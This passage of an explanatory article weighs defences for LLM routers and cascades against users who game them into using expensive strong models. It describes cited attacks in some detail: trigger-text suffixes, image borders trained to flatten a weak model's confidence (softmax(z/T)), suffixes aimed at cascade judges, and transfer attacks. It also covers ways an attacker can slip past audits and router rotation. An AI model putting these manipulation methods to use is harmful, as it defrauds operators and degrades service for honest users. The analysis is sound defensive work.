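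An honest user who needs the strong model for 65% of questions would run out of credits after about 720 questions. Users would also lose credits to the router's mistakes. The RouteLLM routers that Kassem and colleagues tested sent nearly every simple multiplication to the strong model, so a user would spend 20 credits on an answer that the weak model could have given for 1. Letting users decline an upgrade would reduce this problem, but it would interrupt them.

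### Information the user does not write

Elbakoury and colleagues recommend routing on metadata, which can prevent a manipulator from changing where some questions are sent. For example, an application might have separate functions for correcting spelling, summarising a text and reviewing a contract. If the operator always sends spelling corrections to the weak model, trigger text in the spelling box can't change which model handles them.

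Suppose that 60% of a manipulator's questions go through functions fixed to the weak model. Even if trigger text works 90% of the time in the other functions, only 36% of the manipulator's questions reach the strong model. That share is less than the 40% that the cap allowed, and opening new accounts doesn't raise it.

The manipulator can respond by pasting a spelling question into the contract reviewer. The program sets the task type, but the user still chooses the function, so the task type is trustworthy only if the function refuses unrelated work. Honest users get worse answers when a function that always uses the weak model receives an unusually hard request.

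Providers already let customers restrict the models a router can choose. OpenRouter, for example, documents how to limit the choice to one company's models. Microsoft recommends selecting an approved subset and says its router recalibrates for the remaining models. An operator could use these settings to keep the most expensive models away from free accounts. A manipulator would then need a paid account to reach those models.

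InfoQ reports that the longest prompt Microsoft's router can reliably accept depends on the smallest limit among the models in the chosen subset. An operator who adds a small model to save money may therefore cause errors for users with long documents when the router picks that model.

### Trying the weak model first

If the weak and strong models in a cascade cost w and s, each check costs k, and the checker accepts a share a of the weak answers, the average cost of a query is

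w + k + (1 − a) · s.

With w = 1, s = 20 and a = 80%, this is 5 units plus the cost of checking, slightly more than the ordinary router's 4.8. If checks were free, a cascade would be cheaper than always using the strong model as long as the checker accepted more than one weak answer in 20. But even then, if a manipulator got 90% of queries passed on to the strong model, the cascade would cost 19 units per query, compared with 18.1 for the ordinary router, because the operator also pays for the rejected weak answers.

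Whether a cascade is worthwhile can depend on the price of checking. In an illustrative calculation by Elbakoury and colleagues, always using the best model cost 9.8 times as much as using a three-model cascade with an automatic check costing $0.00003. When another language model did the checking, at $0.006 per check, always using the best model cost only 1.9 times as much as the cascade.

A manipulator has to make the weak model's answer look doubtful without spoiling the question for the strong model. Liu and colleagues, who attacked cascades with patterned borders around images in *Forced Deferral*, did this by flattening the weak model's probabilities. If z is the model's list of scores for possible next tokens, they trained the border to push its probabilities towards

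softmax(z/T),

with T equal to 3 or 4. Suppose the model originally gives two possible answers probabilities of 90% and 10%. With T = 3 the target becomes about 68% and 32%, so the model is less certain but still prefers the same answer. When they instead pushed the model towards giving every token the same probability, the cascade's answers were less accurate.

The attacker needed the weak model's internal scores, or those of a related model, but did not need to know how the cascade measured confidence. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, the average probability that Google's small Gemma model assigned to its own answer fell from 0.87 to 0.04, so nearly all queries went to the strong model. A border trained on one set of questions also worked on two others. On an easier set, the cascade's accuracy rose from 74% to 90%, so the attacker got better answers, although the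 test had only 117 questions.

Operators can make this harder by choosing a weak model whose parameters are private. Routers that choose before any model answers may avoid the image attack altogether. Microsoft's router, for example, ignores images when it chooses a model, according to InfoQ. But ignoring images also means that an honest user with a simple question about a complicated picture can't count on getting a model suited to the picture.

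Attackers can also use text to manipulate cascades, which try a weak model first. Sun and colleagues designed suffixes with one part aimed at the weak model and another at the small language model that judged its answers. Across 33 cascade designs, the suffixes raised token cost by up to 149% and running time by up to 109%. Nobody seems to have compared a cascade with an ordinary router under equally strong attacks.

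Honest users with hard questions wait for two answers instead of one, and heavy traffic may also hurt them. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a test in which too many simultaneous requests caused 26 unexpected errors in 151 attempts. When the last model in a cascade failed, users could receive an earlier answer that the checker had rejected. Manipulators who overload the strong model could cause the same failure for everyone else.

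### Rerunning upgraded queries

Manipulators and experts both use the strong model a lot, so a cap can't distinguish them. Rerunning some of their queries on the weak model can tell them apart, because the weak model should do well on most of the manipulators' queries and badly on the experts'.

Suppose that a fifth of the manipulator's questions need the strong model, as in the general traffic, but 90% are upgraded to it. The weak model would then have been good enough for 78% of the upgraded questions. Suppose it would have been good enough for only 10% of the upgraded questions from honest users, including experts. The operator reruns ten upgraded questions from each account on the weak model and investigates the account if at least five of the answers are good enough. This would catch the manipulator about 99% of the time and flag about one honest account in 600. The ten weak answers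 would cost 10 units, half the price of one strong answer.

These figures depend on a reliable way to judge the weak model's answers. If the checker wrongly approved enough of them to make 40% of an expert's upgrades look unnecessary, the same rule would flag 37% of experts. Router mistakes would also make honest people look suspicious. For example, someone who asks for a lot of simple arithmetic may get the strong model every time without trying to.

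Manipulators could switch to a new account before the operator has ten upgraded questions to check. They could also add trigger text only to questions that the weak model answers badly. An audit would find little evidence of this, but the upgrades wouldn't waste much because the strong model is meant to handle those questions.

Elbakoury and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring quality and traffic against a human-graded sample, but they haven't tested this against trigger text. Microsoft already lets developers see how much traffic goes to each model. Its router doesn't store prompts, so a developer who wants to rerun them has to keep copies, which leaves users with less privacy.

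### Changing the router

Replacing the router, as OpenRouter did in 2026, makes old trigger text less useful. But an operator would probably spend far more on each new router than the 98 cents Tang and colleagues paid to observe 120 routing decisions. They recommend limiting how fast users can send queries, but an ordinary user might easily send 120 in a week.

A system could also choose among several routers at random. The attack's success rate would then be roughly the average of its rates on the individual routers. Averaging the MMLU results from Shafran and colleagues gives 73% for their most effective trigger text, which they prepared on the matrix factorisation router. An attacker who knew which router was in use would succeed 78% to 100% of the time. Random choice therefore adds only modest protection, and an attacker could search for text that raises the scores of all four routers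 together.

Switching between routers can also switch honest users to a different model in the middle of a conversation. An earlier version of OpenRouter's documentation warns of "inconsistent behavior and wasted prompt cache". The prompt cache saves the model from processing the earlier part of a conversation again. Microsoft says its customers benefit from caching only when the same model handles consecutive requests that begin with the same text.

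Keeping one model for the whole conversation solves this problem but may help the attacker. If the first message determines the model, a single successful trigger text could get the attacker strong answers to every later question. The operator could instead assign each account a router at random and keep that assignment. This also avoids the changes of model, but it gives the attacker a fixed router to study.

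### Hiding the router's choice

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack depends on seeing which model the router chose, and that some services may not reveal this. They used only the chosen model's name, so OpenRouter would not have stopped them by withholding just the explanations of its choices.

Customers who pay by model need the model's name to check their bills. Microsoft advises developers to record the name for every response so they can see which models handle their traffic. Users of a flat-price application don't need it for billing, but if they get a poor answer, they may still want to know whether a weaker model wrote it.

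Providers could compromise by reporting only daily totals for each model. Developers could still check their bills, but someone who sent 120 different queries in a day would learn only how many had reached the strong model, not which ones. Collecting 120 labelled examples would take 120 days or 120 accounts. Honest developers would also find it harder to work out why a particular answer was bad. No provider discussed here offers this arrangement.

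Attackers can also look for other clues to which model answered. Shafran and colleagues expect that response times could reveal it, and Tang and colleagues tried to recognise ChatGPT's models by their writing style. These clues are less reliable than a model's name, so the attacker would probably need more queries.

Transfer attacks need no labels from the target router. In the 2026 test of OpenRouter, trigger text that Tang and colleagues prepared without seeing the router's decisions had an average upgrade rate of at least 23%, compared with at least 64% for the suffix based on 120 decisions. In the example with 20-unit answers, upgrade rates of 23% and 64% would raise the operator's mean cost by just under 4% with hidden choices and about 10% with visible ones. Hiding the choices would then save roughly as much as the 40% cap without taking strong answers away from experts, but only until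 someone published trigger text that worked on the hidden router.
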